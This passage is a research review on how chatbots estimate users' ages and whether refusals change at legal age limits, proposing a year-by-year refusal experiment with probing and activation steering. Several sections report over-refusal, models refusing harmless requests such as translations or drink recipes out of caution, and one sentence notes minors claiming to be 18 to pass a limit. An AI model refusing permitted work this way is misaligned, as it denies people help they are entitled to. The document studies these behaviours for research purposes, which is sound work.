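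The table shows how often the estimate was in the right age group, with children defined as under 13 and adults as 18 or over. A guess of 7 for a 12-year-old would therefore count as correct.

| User | Explicit statement | Single hint | Average over a series of hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5 | 91% | 50% | 41% |
| Age 7 | 92% | 16% | 42% |
| Age 9 | 95% | 6% | 28% |
| Age 11 | 96% | 3% | 8% |
| Teenager | – | 78% | 87% |
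| Adult | – | 79% | 99% |

The chatbots usually recognised children who stated their age explicitly, but not always. In one conversation, ChatGPT read a birth date in 2020 and said that the user was 5, then changed its estimate to 16 when the researchers asked for a number. When children gave hints instead, the chatbots recognised 19 percent of them after one hint and 42 percent after the last.

The researchers suggest that chatbots may be better at recognising older users, or more willing to state those users' ages. A simpler possible explanation is that chatbots assume a user is a teenager or an adult unless there is strong evidence of a child. That assumption alone would produce high scores for older users and low scores for children. Clues to a user's age also become more ambiguous close to the limit. For example, an 11-year-old's question about single-celled organisms could easily come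 from a 13-year-old.

No chatbot blocked a user in any of the 720 conversations with simulated children. In two conversations, the chatbot advised the child to have a trusted adult nearby or available to talk to, but it did not ask for a parent's consent.

This is strong evidence that stating an age under 13 did not end a conversation, at least for people using these services without an account. But it isn't evidence about refusals, because the last request in every conversation was for a short poem about dogs, which is suitable at any age. A chatbot that wrote the poem for a 9-year-old might still have refused to help the same child buy alcohol.

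### Limits outside the chatbot

Companies can also set an age limit for the whole service. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but gives them a more restricted version.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how they use the service over time. If it predicts that the user is a minor, or if OpenAI isn't confident about the user's age, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role-play. Adults whom the model mistakes for minors can regain full access by taking a selfie for an identity-checking company.

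A service can have a sharp age limit even if its chatbot represents age smoothly. Suppose a separate system labels each account "under 18" or "18 or over". For accounts labeled "under 18", the service could block certain requests before they reach the chatbot, add stricter instructions to the prompt, or check the reply before the user sees it. The same request could then get different replies under the two labels, even if the chatbot's activations for 17 and 18 were no further apart than those for 16 and 17.

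The label divides users sharply into minors and adults, but it may not match their real ages. People don't suddenly use ChatGPT at different hours when they turn 18, so a prediction that relied only on such habits would apply the adult version to some 17-year-olds and the restricted version to some 19-year-olds.

Systems that label accounts by age complicate experiments on refusals. If a researcher changes the birth date on a ChatGPT account and the replies change at 18, the account label could be the cause. If the researcher types "I'm 17" into an account that OpenAI treats as an adult's, the chatbot may have to apply the age rule itself. Open models that researchers run on their own computers have no account labels, which makes them easier to study but less like the services most people use.

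### Detecting a minor from the conversation

Many services that use chatbots have no account data for estimating a user's age. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a system that identifies users under 18 from the conversation alone. They tested it on 1,665 artificial Chinese dialogues that contain no direct statement of age or stage of life.

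The system uses a small Gemini model with extra steps around it. It has to separate evidence about the user from remarks about other people, for example when a parent asks for help with a child's homework. It also has to support its decision with quotations from the dialogue and compare the case with similar ones from a training set.

With these steps, 94 percent of the users the system identified as minors were minors, and it found 90 percent of all minors. When the researchers asked the same Gemini model directly, the figures were 83 and 88 percent. The extra steps therefore mainly reduced the number of adults the model mistook for minors.

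Fifty adult volunteers also judged 40 of the dialogues. They were right 83 percent of the time on the easy ones but only 55 percent on five borderline cases, little better than guessing. Even a chatbot that represents the law accurately may therefore be unable to apply an age limit of 18 precisely when it has only indirect clues to the user's age.

The results also don't show that the system detects the 18th birthday. About half of the dialogues in the full set were labelled by whether the user was studying a school subject or something for adults, such as a professional examination. A model could do well on these by separating school pupils from university students and workers, but it might then misclassify an 18-year-old who is still in the last year of school.

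When there isn't enough evidence of a user's age, Zhang and colleagues' system puts the user in the adult group, while ChatGPT applies the safer version. An 18-year-old whose age neither system can determine could therefore get an adult's replies from Zhang's system and a minor's from ChatGPT.

### Experiments that come close to a legal limit

Searches of arXiv, the main site for AI preprints, found no test that changes only a user's stated age, one year at a time, across the age limits of 18 or 21. Several experiments use part of this design.

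*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) used simulated children in four age groups, from 6–8 to 15–17, so it included no users aged 18 or over. The younger children wrote run-on sentences with spelling mistakes, while the older ones used slang. The scoring also differed by group, with emotional safety making up 25 percent of the score for the youngest and 5 percent for the oldest. A difference in results between two groups could therefore come from age, writing style or scoring.

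*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compared how often image generators refused to make sexualised pictures of girls described as 10, 14 or 18. These ages are those of the person in the picture, not the user's. They are also four years apart, so a sharp drop in refusals between 14 and 18 would fit a boundary at 15, 16, 17 or 18.

A study of criminal law comes closest to combining a legal age limit with measurements inside a model. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) created 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. Each pair has one version in which the facts establish the charge and another in which one decisive fact is changed so that they no longer do. Some of the changes make the defendant too young for criminal responsibility, which in China usually begins at 16.

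These cases belong to a group called culpability, along with cases of mental incapacity and unavoidable mistakes about the law. Qwen3 8B gave a guilty verdict for both versions in roughly half of the culpability pairs used for development. The researchers could correct about three quarters of these errors by adding a suitable direction to the model's activations, but this also tended to weaken the correct guilty verdict in the matching case.

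Wang and colleagues do not report separate results for age, so the effect could come mostly from the other grounds. They also measured verdicts, not refusals, and did not compare defendants a year apart in age. Researchers could still use their method to study age limits by keeping the cases in which only the defendant's age matters and varying that age from 12 to 20.

### A year-by-year test

*AdaT2* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether customer-service chatbots follow their policies. It treats each condition in a policy as a boundary between two groups of requests that the chatbot must handle differently, and counts tests of each side separately. An age limit of 18 therefore needs one test with a 17-year-old and another with someone 18 or older, because a chatbot that refused everyone would pass the first.

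They also distinguish limits that a company has written into the chatbot's instructions or tools from those the model infers from general knowledge. With age limits, for example, a company might tell its chatbot not to discuss alcohol with anyone under 18, while the chatbot may have learned from its training text that Austrians can buy beer at 16.

A simple test would make the same request in separate conversations, changing only the age the user states at the start, from "I'm 13" to "I'm 25" in one-year steps. The test should be repeated with several requests that have different legal age limits, one that has no legal limit but that a cautious chatbot might still refuse, and one unrelated to age.

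| Request | If the reply follows the law | If the chatbot treats everyone under 18 as too young for alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I buy beer in Graz?" | Changes between 15 and 16 | Changes between 17 and 18 |
| "Can I buy vodka in Graz?" | Changes between 17 and 18 | Changes between 17 and 18 |
| "Can I buy beer in Chicago?" | Changes between 20 and 21 | Changes between 17 and 18 |
| "How do I make a vodka martini?" | Stays the same | Changes between 17 and 18 |
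| "How do I make lentil soup?" | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The beer questions can distinguish the two explanations, but the vodka question in Graz can't, because both explanations predict a change at 18. The martini recipe is useful for measuring refusals. No law restricts reading it to people 18 or older, so any change at that age would probably come from the developer's rules or the model's own caution.

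Researchers should record correct answers and refusals separately, because a chatbot might state the law correctly whatever age the user gives and still refuse to give anyone under 21 a recipe for an alcoholic drink.

The person or model scoring the replies must not see the user's age. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, the judge applied a standard for teenagers. If a judge switched to an adult standard for users aged 18 and over, the share of replies counted as unsuitable would drop at 18 even if the chatbot recommended the same films to everyone. The scorer should answer a question that doesn't depend on age, such as whether the reply includes a film rated R.

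If *r*(*a*) is the share of refusals at age *a*, researchers can measure the extra drop at 18 as

*E* = [*r*(17) − *r*(18)] − ½([*r*(16) − *r*(17)] + [*r*(18) − *r*(19)]).

*E* is the change between 17 and 18 minus the average of the changes from 16 to 17 and from 18 to 19. Suppose a chatbot refuses to give the martini recipe 64 percent of the time at 16, 60 percent at 17, 20 percent at 18 and 18 percent at 19. The drop at 18 is 40 points and the average of the other two drops is 3, so *E* is 37 points. If the refusal rates were 70, 57, 43 and 30 percent, *E* would be only 1 point, even though the rate fell by 40 points between 16 and 19.

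Chatbots can reply differently to the same request, so each age must be tested in many conversations. With *n* independent replies per age, the standard error of *E* is at most √(1.25/*n*), which is 5 percentage points for 500 replies. An extra drop of 10 points would then barely be distinguishable from random variation. Using the same set of differently worded requests at every age would probably reduce the error, because some wordings lead to more refusals than others.

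Two variations would help show what the chatbot is responding to. In one, a 40-year-old user mentions a 17- or 18-year-old daughter before asking for the recipe. If the refusals still change with the daughter's age, the chatbot is responding to the number or the mention of a minor rather than the user's age. In the other, the prompt gives the user's age as a fact from their account. When users state their own age, a chatbot might treat "I'm 18" as less reliable than "I'm 19", because minors who want to get past a limit have a reason to claim to be exactly 18. That would shift part of the change in refusals from 18 to 19.

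Researchers should first run the test on an open model with no system prompt, where no account label can affect the result. They could then repeat it in a consumer app, using a new account for each conversation so that the app can't remember an earlier age. If refusals change sharply at 18 when researchers alter the account's birth date but not when they alter the age in the message, the limit probably lies outside the chatbot.

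## Whether internal structure predicts refusals

Researchers can often predict from a model's activations whether it is about to refuse. No published experiment seems to show that the model's representation of a user's age causes any of those refusals. The closest evidence concerns a different boundary, the date when a model's training data ends. Whether a question was about events before or after that date poorly predicted whether one model would refuse to answer it.

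### From an age to a refusal

Suppose a 17-year-old in Graz asks for a vodka martini recipe from a chatbot whose developer doesn't want it to give users recipes for drinks they are too young to buy. Refusing because of the user's age then depends on five linked steps.

| Link | In this example | Where a gradual signal could become sharp | How the link could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 17 | A step in the activations between 17 and 18 | The model takes the user for an adult |
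| Applicable limit | 18 for spirits | – | The model recalls the American limit of 21 |
| Status | Too young | A steep comparison of the age with the limit | The model never makes the comparison |
| Policy | No recipe | A rule with only two outcomes | The model treats recipes as harmless at any age |
| Answer | A refusal | The choice of the first word | The reply opens like a refusal and then gives the recipe |

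If each of the five links worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 59 percent of the time. A probe that reads the age perfectly could therefore predict refusals badly. A model can also refuse correctly when a link has failed. For example, a model that wrongly recalls a limit of 21 will refuse the 17-year-old as intended, but it will also wrongly refuse a 19-year-old.

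Some refusals may bypass the chain. The word "vodka" might be enough to trigger one, just as words like "explicit" made some models more likely to refuse teenagers' requests for films. The comparison in the third link is also conjecture when applied to ages, since researchers have traced a full comparison with a limit only for line breaks.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that when models reason in writing before they answer, their refusals depend on both the activations and the written reasoning. Steering the activations worked less well when the researchers kept the original reasoning than when they let the model write new reasoning. If the reasoning already contains "the user is 17", editing the age in the activations may therefore have little effect.

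### The training cutoff as a stand-in for an age limit

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. Like a legal age limit, it divides a continuous quantity in two, and some models refuse questions on one side of it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked 784 factual questions of three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. Of the questions, 488 were about events after the cutoff and 296 were about earlier facts, some well known and some obscure.

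For Qwen3 1.7B, a probe on the activation at the end of the question identified which side of the cutoff the question fell on 98.2 percent of the time. Classifiers that used only features of the text, such as its words, its length and the year it mentioned, were right 94.0 to 95.2 percent of the time. Nearly every question about an event after the cutoff names a year, so the text alone is usually enough to classify it. The probe was only 3 percentage points more accurate than the best text classifier, and Kazei treats its result as a check on the questions, not as evidence about the model's internal state.

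A probe that separates minors from adults faces an even harder baseline. If users state their age, the text alone is enough to sort them perfectly, so the probe can at best match that accuracy. Leaving out the stated age may not solve this, since topic and style can also reveal it, and Garg's word counter was as accurate as the best probe.

Like a probe for adulthood, the cutoff probe can't show whether activations change abruptly at the boundary. The labels near the boundary are unreliable, because 107 questions labelled as being about later events have answers that the dataset itself dates to before the stated cutoff. The cutoff is also inexact in science, where Qwen had apparently learned about a handful of later events at companies such as OpenAI and SpaceX. Kazei concludes that the probe partly detects a question's subject rather than its date.

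### Refusing or inventing an answer

The cutoff had a clear effect on refusals but didn't determine them. Qwen refused 147 of the 488 questions about later events, answered 246 wrongly and got 95 right. It refused none of the questions about earlier events, though it got 156 of those wrong. Even with a perfect probe for the cutoff, predicting a refusal for every later question would be right only 30 percent of the time. Similarly, a chatbot might refuse only minors but still answer most of their questions.

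Kazei also trained probes to predict whether a model that didn't answer correctly would refuse or invent an answer. For Qwen, the probe beat the best text classifier by 7.4 percentage points across all questions. The advantage was 9.6 points on questions about later events alone, where the cutoff can't separate refusals from inventions. For Gemma 2 2B, the advantage across all questions was 16.3 points.

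For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's lead over the text classifiers was only 2.2 points, which could be noise. Llama refused 97.5 percent of the later questions that it failed to answer correctly, so there was little left to predict once the date was known from the text. On two other sets of questions, where refusals didn't follow a date, Llama's probe beat the text classifiers by 18 and 25 points.

This approach suits research on age limits better than the cutoff probe does. Researchers could use a probe to predict which requests from 17-year-old users the chatbot refuses. Because all the users would be the same age, the probe couldn't succeed by detecting age.

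Even so, a probe that beats a simple text classifier shows only that the model has already done computation towards its reply that the classifier can't do. A good enough text classifier could in principle match any probe, because the model computes the activation from the prompt.

Kazei then tested whether the direction found by the probe affects refusals, using 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. The test pushed the activation at the end of each question towards refusal just once, after the last layer.

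| Size of the push, relative to the activation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply opens like a refusal | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Whole reply is a refusal | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |

Most of the replies began with words such as "As of" and then gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, also led to a refusal about a third of the time. Changing the activations therefore seems to work by determining how the reply begins. In research on age limits, a score based on the first word could count a reply as a refusal even if it went on to provide a recipe that a 17-year-old asked for.

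### Refusals based on ignorance and on rules

A chatbot may refuse a request because it lacks the knowledge to answer, as with a question about next year's election, or because it is following a rule, as when the user is a minor. Son, Kim and colleagues tested whether these two kinds of refusal look alike in a model's activations (*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, 2026). They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for the private number of a real person. The other two were similar requests that the model could answer.

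The average change in activations from the answerable prompt to the refused one pointed in a similar direction for safety refusals and knowledge refusals. In three models and a specially trained version of each, the peak cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50 percent.

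A refusal probe trained on questions about the training cutoff may therefore do badly on age-based refusals. The two kinds of refusal also became most distinct in the last few layers, which is consistent with the model computing whether to refuse before it computes the reason. If age-based refusals work this way, a probe in a middle layer might detect that the chatbot will refuse a 17-year-old without showing that age is the reason.

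The matched prompts are a useful pattern for an age experiment, but Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six model versions refused the two prompts they were supposed to refuse and answered the other two. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the kind of request, even if it detected nothing related to the decision to refuse. Testing requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers would help to distinguish the kind of request from the decision.

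### Refusals that are mistakes

Some age-based refusals would be correct, and others would be errors, which researchers call over-refusals. Refusing to help a 17-year-old buy vodka in Graz may be what the developer wants, but refusing to translate a wine label for the same user probably isn't.

Earlier research found that refusals of harmful requests depend largely on a single direction in a model's activations. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested whether over-refusals depend on the same direction. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to perform tasks such as translation on harmless, sensitive and harmful texts. For each task, they computed the direction from the average activation for answered requests to the average for refused ones.

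In Llama, one direction captured 79.7 percent of the variation among the tasks' directions for harmful requests, but only 46.9 percent for over-refusals. The difference was much smaller in Qwen2.5 7B (78.9 and 74.6 percent) and Gemma 3 4B (73.5 and 67.3 percent). The claim that over-refusals vary more by task is therefore well supported only for Llama.

Llama's over-refusal rate also depended on the task. It refused 36.7 percent of the harmless translation requests, 27.7 percent of requests to judge the sentiment of a text and 24.0 percent of requests for keywords. It refused 1.6 percent of requests to label parts of speech, and no requests to decrypt a text or answer questions from a supplied passage. The translation rate is based on only 49 requests. The decryption task hid the sensitive words in a cipher, so part of the variation may come from what the model could read.

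A probe almost perfectly separated over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests as early as the first layer. Maskey and colleagues warn that this may only reflect wording, because the two groups of prompts came from different sources and harmful instructions use different words. The year in the cutoff questions caused the same problem. Within a single task, refused and answered requests were much less distinct from each other than the tasks were.

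Weakening the general refusal direction reduced over-refusals from 55 to 25 percent, but reduced correct refusals even more, from 65 to 20 percent. A method adapted to each task eliminated over-refusals and left correct refusals at 30 percent. An experiment on age should therefore cover several tasks, since a signal that predicts when a chatbot refuses to give 17-year-olds recipes might not predict when it refuses to translate for them.

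### What the model takes the user to be

There is evidence that a model's estimate of its user's intentions affects whether it refuses, but not that its estimate of the user's age does. Holmov and colleagues measured how benign or hostile the user's intentions appeared to Llama 3.1 8B. That value alone predicted with 88 percent accuracy whether the model would refuse, over 390 prompts. Changing the estimate without changing the text of the requests also changed how often the model refused. Changing its estimate of the user's gender had about as much effect as a random change.

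Chatbots clearly represent some traits of their users, such as gender, without using them to decide whether to refuse, and age might be another such trait for many requests. Age might also affect refusals indirectly, if a model infers worse intent from a teenager's question about alcohol than from a 40-year-old's.

A signal that predicts refusals may still not account for a change in them. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that adding a blank picture to a request can change whether a model refuses it. The researchers measured a refusal signal at the end of the prompt, worked out how it related to refusals of requests without a picture, and used that relation to predict refusals with the blank picture. The signal moved in the same direction as refusals in three of five models but didn't reflect the change in the other two.

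Researchers could apply the same method to ages by fitting the relation between a signal and refusals for 18-year-old users, then checking whether the signals for 17-year-olds predict how much more often the model refuses them.

### The best direction for reading and for steering

Researchers often train a probe and then steer the model along the probe's direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the direction that reads a concept best is usually not the one that changes the model's behaviour most. They compared a whole range of directions,

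*w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the average activations of two groups, Σ describes how activations vary within each group and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, *w* points along Δ. When λ is small, *w* gives little weight to dimensions in which members of the same group vary widely.

Suppose, for example, that the averages for minors and adults differ by 1 in each of two dimensions. Within each group, the first dimension has a variance of 9, because it also depends on the request, and the second has a variance of 1. With λ = 0, the probe's weights on the two dimensions are in the ratio 1 to 9, so it relies almost entirely on the second. If refusals depend only on the first dimension, a push of length 1 along the probe's direction moves that dimension by 0.11, while the same push along Δ moves it by 0.71. Steering along the probe's direction could therefore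 make it look as if age had no effect on refusals.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in models from three families. They compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δ than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of steering along Δ. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, but directions between them were 27 to 56 percent stronger. That extra effect shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

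They also steered the models towards not knowing the answer, which is closer to refusal. In two of the three models, the best probe's direction did this about as well as Δ. Steering raised the share of questions that the models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points when the original wrong answer had varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when the model had repeated the same wrong answer.

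A change in age might affect borderline requests far more than ones that a chatbot nearly always refuses or answers. The layer matters as well as the direction. Cacioli found that the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers was easiest to detect in the middle layers but had little effect on comparisons there.

### Gradual changes with abrupt effects

Even if a model represents age as a smooth curve, its refusals can change suddenly with age if the readout that turns this representation into a reply is steep. The choice of the first word can be enough to make it steep, because a model that always picks the more likely opening switches replies at a single point on the curve.

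Kazei measured a steep change of this kind in Qwen by pushing activations along the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature. As the push grew from 12 to 46 percent of the activation's usual length, the probability of a refusal opening rose from about 0 to about 1. The push came after the last layer, so the sudden change doesn't require a boundary earlier in the model.

Earlier layers can also produce abrupt changes. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) gradually turned an activation in an early layer towards another direction and measured the change near the end of the model. Small turns had little effect, but larger ones had much more. Researchers call this range of small turns an activation plateau. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the edit and the measurement.

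In six models, the plateau ended sooner along directions for concepts such as gender and wealth than along mixtures of two such directions. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the sizes of the turn along two directions, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the sizes at which each ends the plateau alone, the edge of the plateau is roughly

(*x*₁/*a*₁)*ᵖ* + (*x*₂/*a*₂)*ᵖ* = 1.

With *p* = 2, a mixture of two equally sensitive directions ends the plateau at the same distance as either one alone. For gender and wealth in Gemma 2 9B, *p* was 2.4, so an even mixture has to go about 6 percent further to end the plateau. For random directions, *p* was about 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see this difference as a sign that models suppress small errors while preserving changes in meaningful features.

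The effect is small, but it suggests a test for ages. If models have a status feature for adulthood, an activation for a 17-year-old should leave its plateau after a smaller push towards 18 than towards 16. A plateau around 17 wouldn't be enough to show that the feature exists, since weekdays have similar plateaus and no legal limits.

### Gradual changes with gradual effects

Other experiments found smooth changes in a model's output. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), Marro, Evangelista and colleagues blended the vectors that Llama 3 8B uses for "apples" and "bananas" before the first layer. When they asked the model whether the blend was red, its answer moved smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the share of "bananas" increased.

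They also changed the weight words received when the model copied information between tokens. With four repetitions of "apple" at full weight, the model counted four fruits. As the weight fell, the most likely answer became 3, then 2 and then 1. The probability of each answer rose and fell gradually, but the most likely answer jumped from one whole number to the next, so recording only the final reply would miss the gradual change.

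When Marro and colleagues blended "apple" and "banana" and asked for the fruit's most common colour, the model answered "green" for some of the blends, although it answered red for apples and yellow for bananas. Researchers could blend "17" and "18" in the same way and ask whether the person is an adult, but the halfway point may not mean seventeen and a half, because a blend can have properties that neither original has.

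These results don't contradict the ones on plateaus, because the experiments changed activations in different places and measured different things. The fruit question also has no legal or numerical limit. Only experiments that vary age can show whether a model's refusals change gradually or abruptly between 17 and 18.

### An experiment that would answer the question

If researchers also recorded activations and changed the model's internal representation of the user's age, the year-by-year test of refusals could show whether that representation affects them. The test would need an open chat model, users of every age from 13 to 25, and requests involving age limits of 16, 18 and 21, along with an invented limit of 23 stated in the prompt.

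The requests also have to vary in how likely the model is to refuse them, because age can't affect the outcome if the model always refuses or always complies. They could follow the design of *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), which uses 300 requests on ten topics at five levels of harm, each with two paraphrases. The paper also asks the model in a separate conversation whether it would refuse, and its answer could be compared with the probe's prediction.

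Users' ages should appear in several forms. Some users would state their age, others would give a birth date along with today's date, and others would write something like "My sister is 15, and I'm two years older." A final group would give only hints, such as a question about school. This group would test whether a signal that works for stated ages also works in ordinary conversation.

The text-only baseline should receive all the relevant information in the text, including the user's age, the applicable limit, whether the user has reached it and the words of the request. The probe then has to predict refusals better than this baseline on requests that neither was trained on. All versions of a request should go in the same set, either training or test, since otherwise the probe could be tested on a request from its training set with only the age changed. Training on limits of 16 and 18 and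 testing on 21 would show whether the signal depends on the applicable limit or on the specific numbers used in training.

The most informative prediction is about pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the age is "17" or "18". Changing the age is the same edit in every request, but it may stop the model refusing some requests and not affect others. If the internal status signal changes most in the requests where the refusal disappears, and the baseline can't predict which ones those are, the signal is probably part of how the model applies the age limit.

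**Changing the age inside the model.** Because the ages are given indirectly, researchers can try to change the age inside the model without changing any words. In the message about the sister, for example, the user is 17, but "17" doesn't appear. Researchers could average the activations for many different sums that lead to 17, do the same for 18, and replace one average with the other after the model has worked out the age. Before measuring refusals, they should ask the model how old the user is. If it still answers 17, the replacement has failed, and an unchanged refusal rate wouldn't show whether the age affects refusals.

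If *r*(17) and *r*(18) are the refusal rates for real 17- and 18-year-old users, and *r*(17→18) is the rate after the replacement, the share of the difference that the replacement reproduces is

*M* = [*r*(17) − *r*(17→18)] / [*r*(17) − *r*(18)].

With refusal rates of 60, 20 and 30 percent, *M* would be (60 − 30)/(60 − 20), or 75 percent. Replacing 16 with 17 and 18 with 19 would show how much any one-year change affects refusals. Making random changes of the same size and testing the edit on unrelated text would show whether the edit simply disrupts the model.

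| Distance from 17 to 18 in the activations | Effect of the replacement on refusals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually wide | Large only from 17 to 18 | A step that affects refusals |
| Normal | Large only from 17 to 18 | A smooth age curve with a steep readout |
| Unusually wide | None | A step that refusals don't depend on, or a copy of the age that the edit missed |
| Normal | Small and similar for every year | A gradual effect of age |

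If the model uses the right limit for questions about beer in Chicago, replacing 20 with 21 should change its replies, while replacing 17 with 18 should not. If replacing 17 with 18 changes them instead, the model is probably relying on a general signal for "minor", which gives the wrong answer there for 18- to 20-year-olds.
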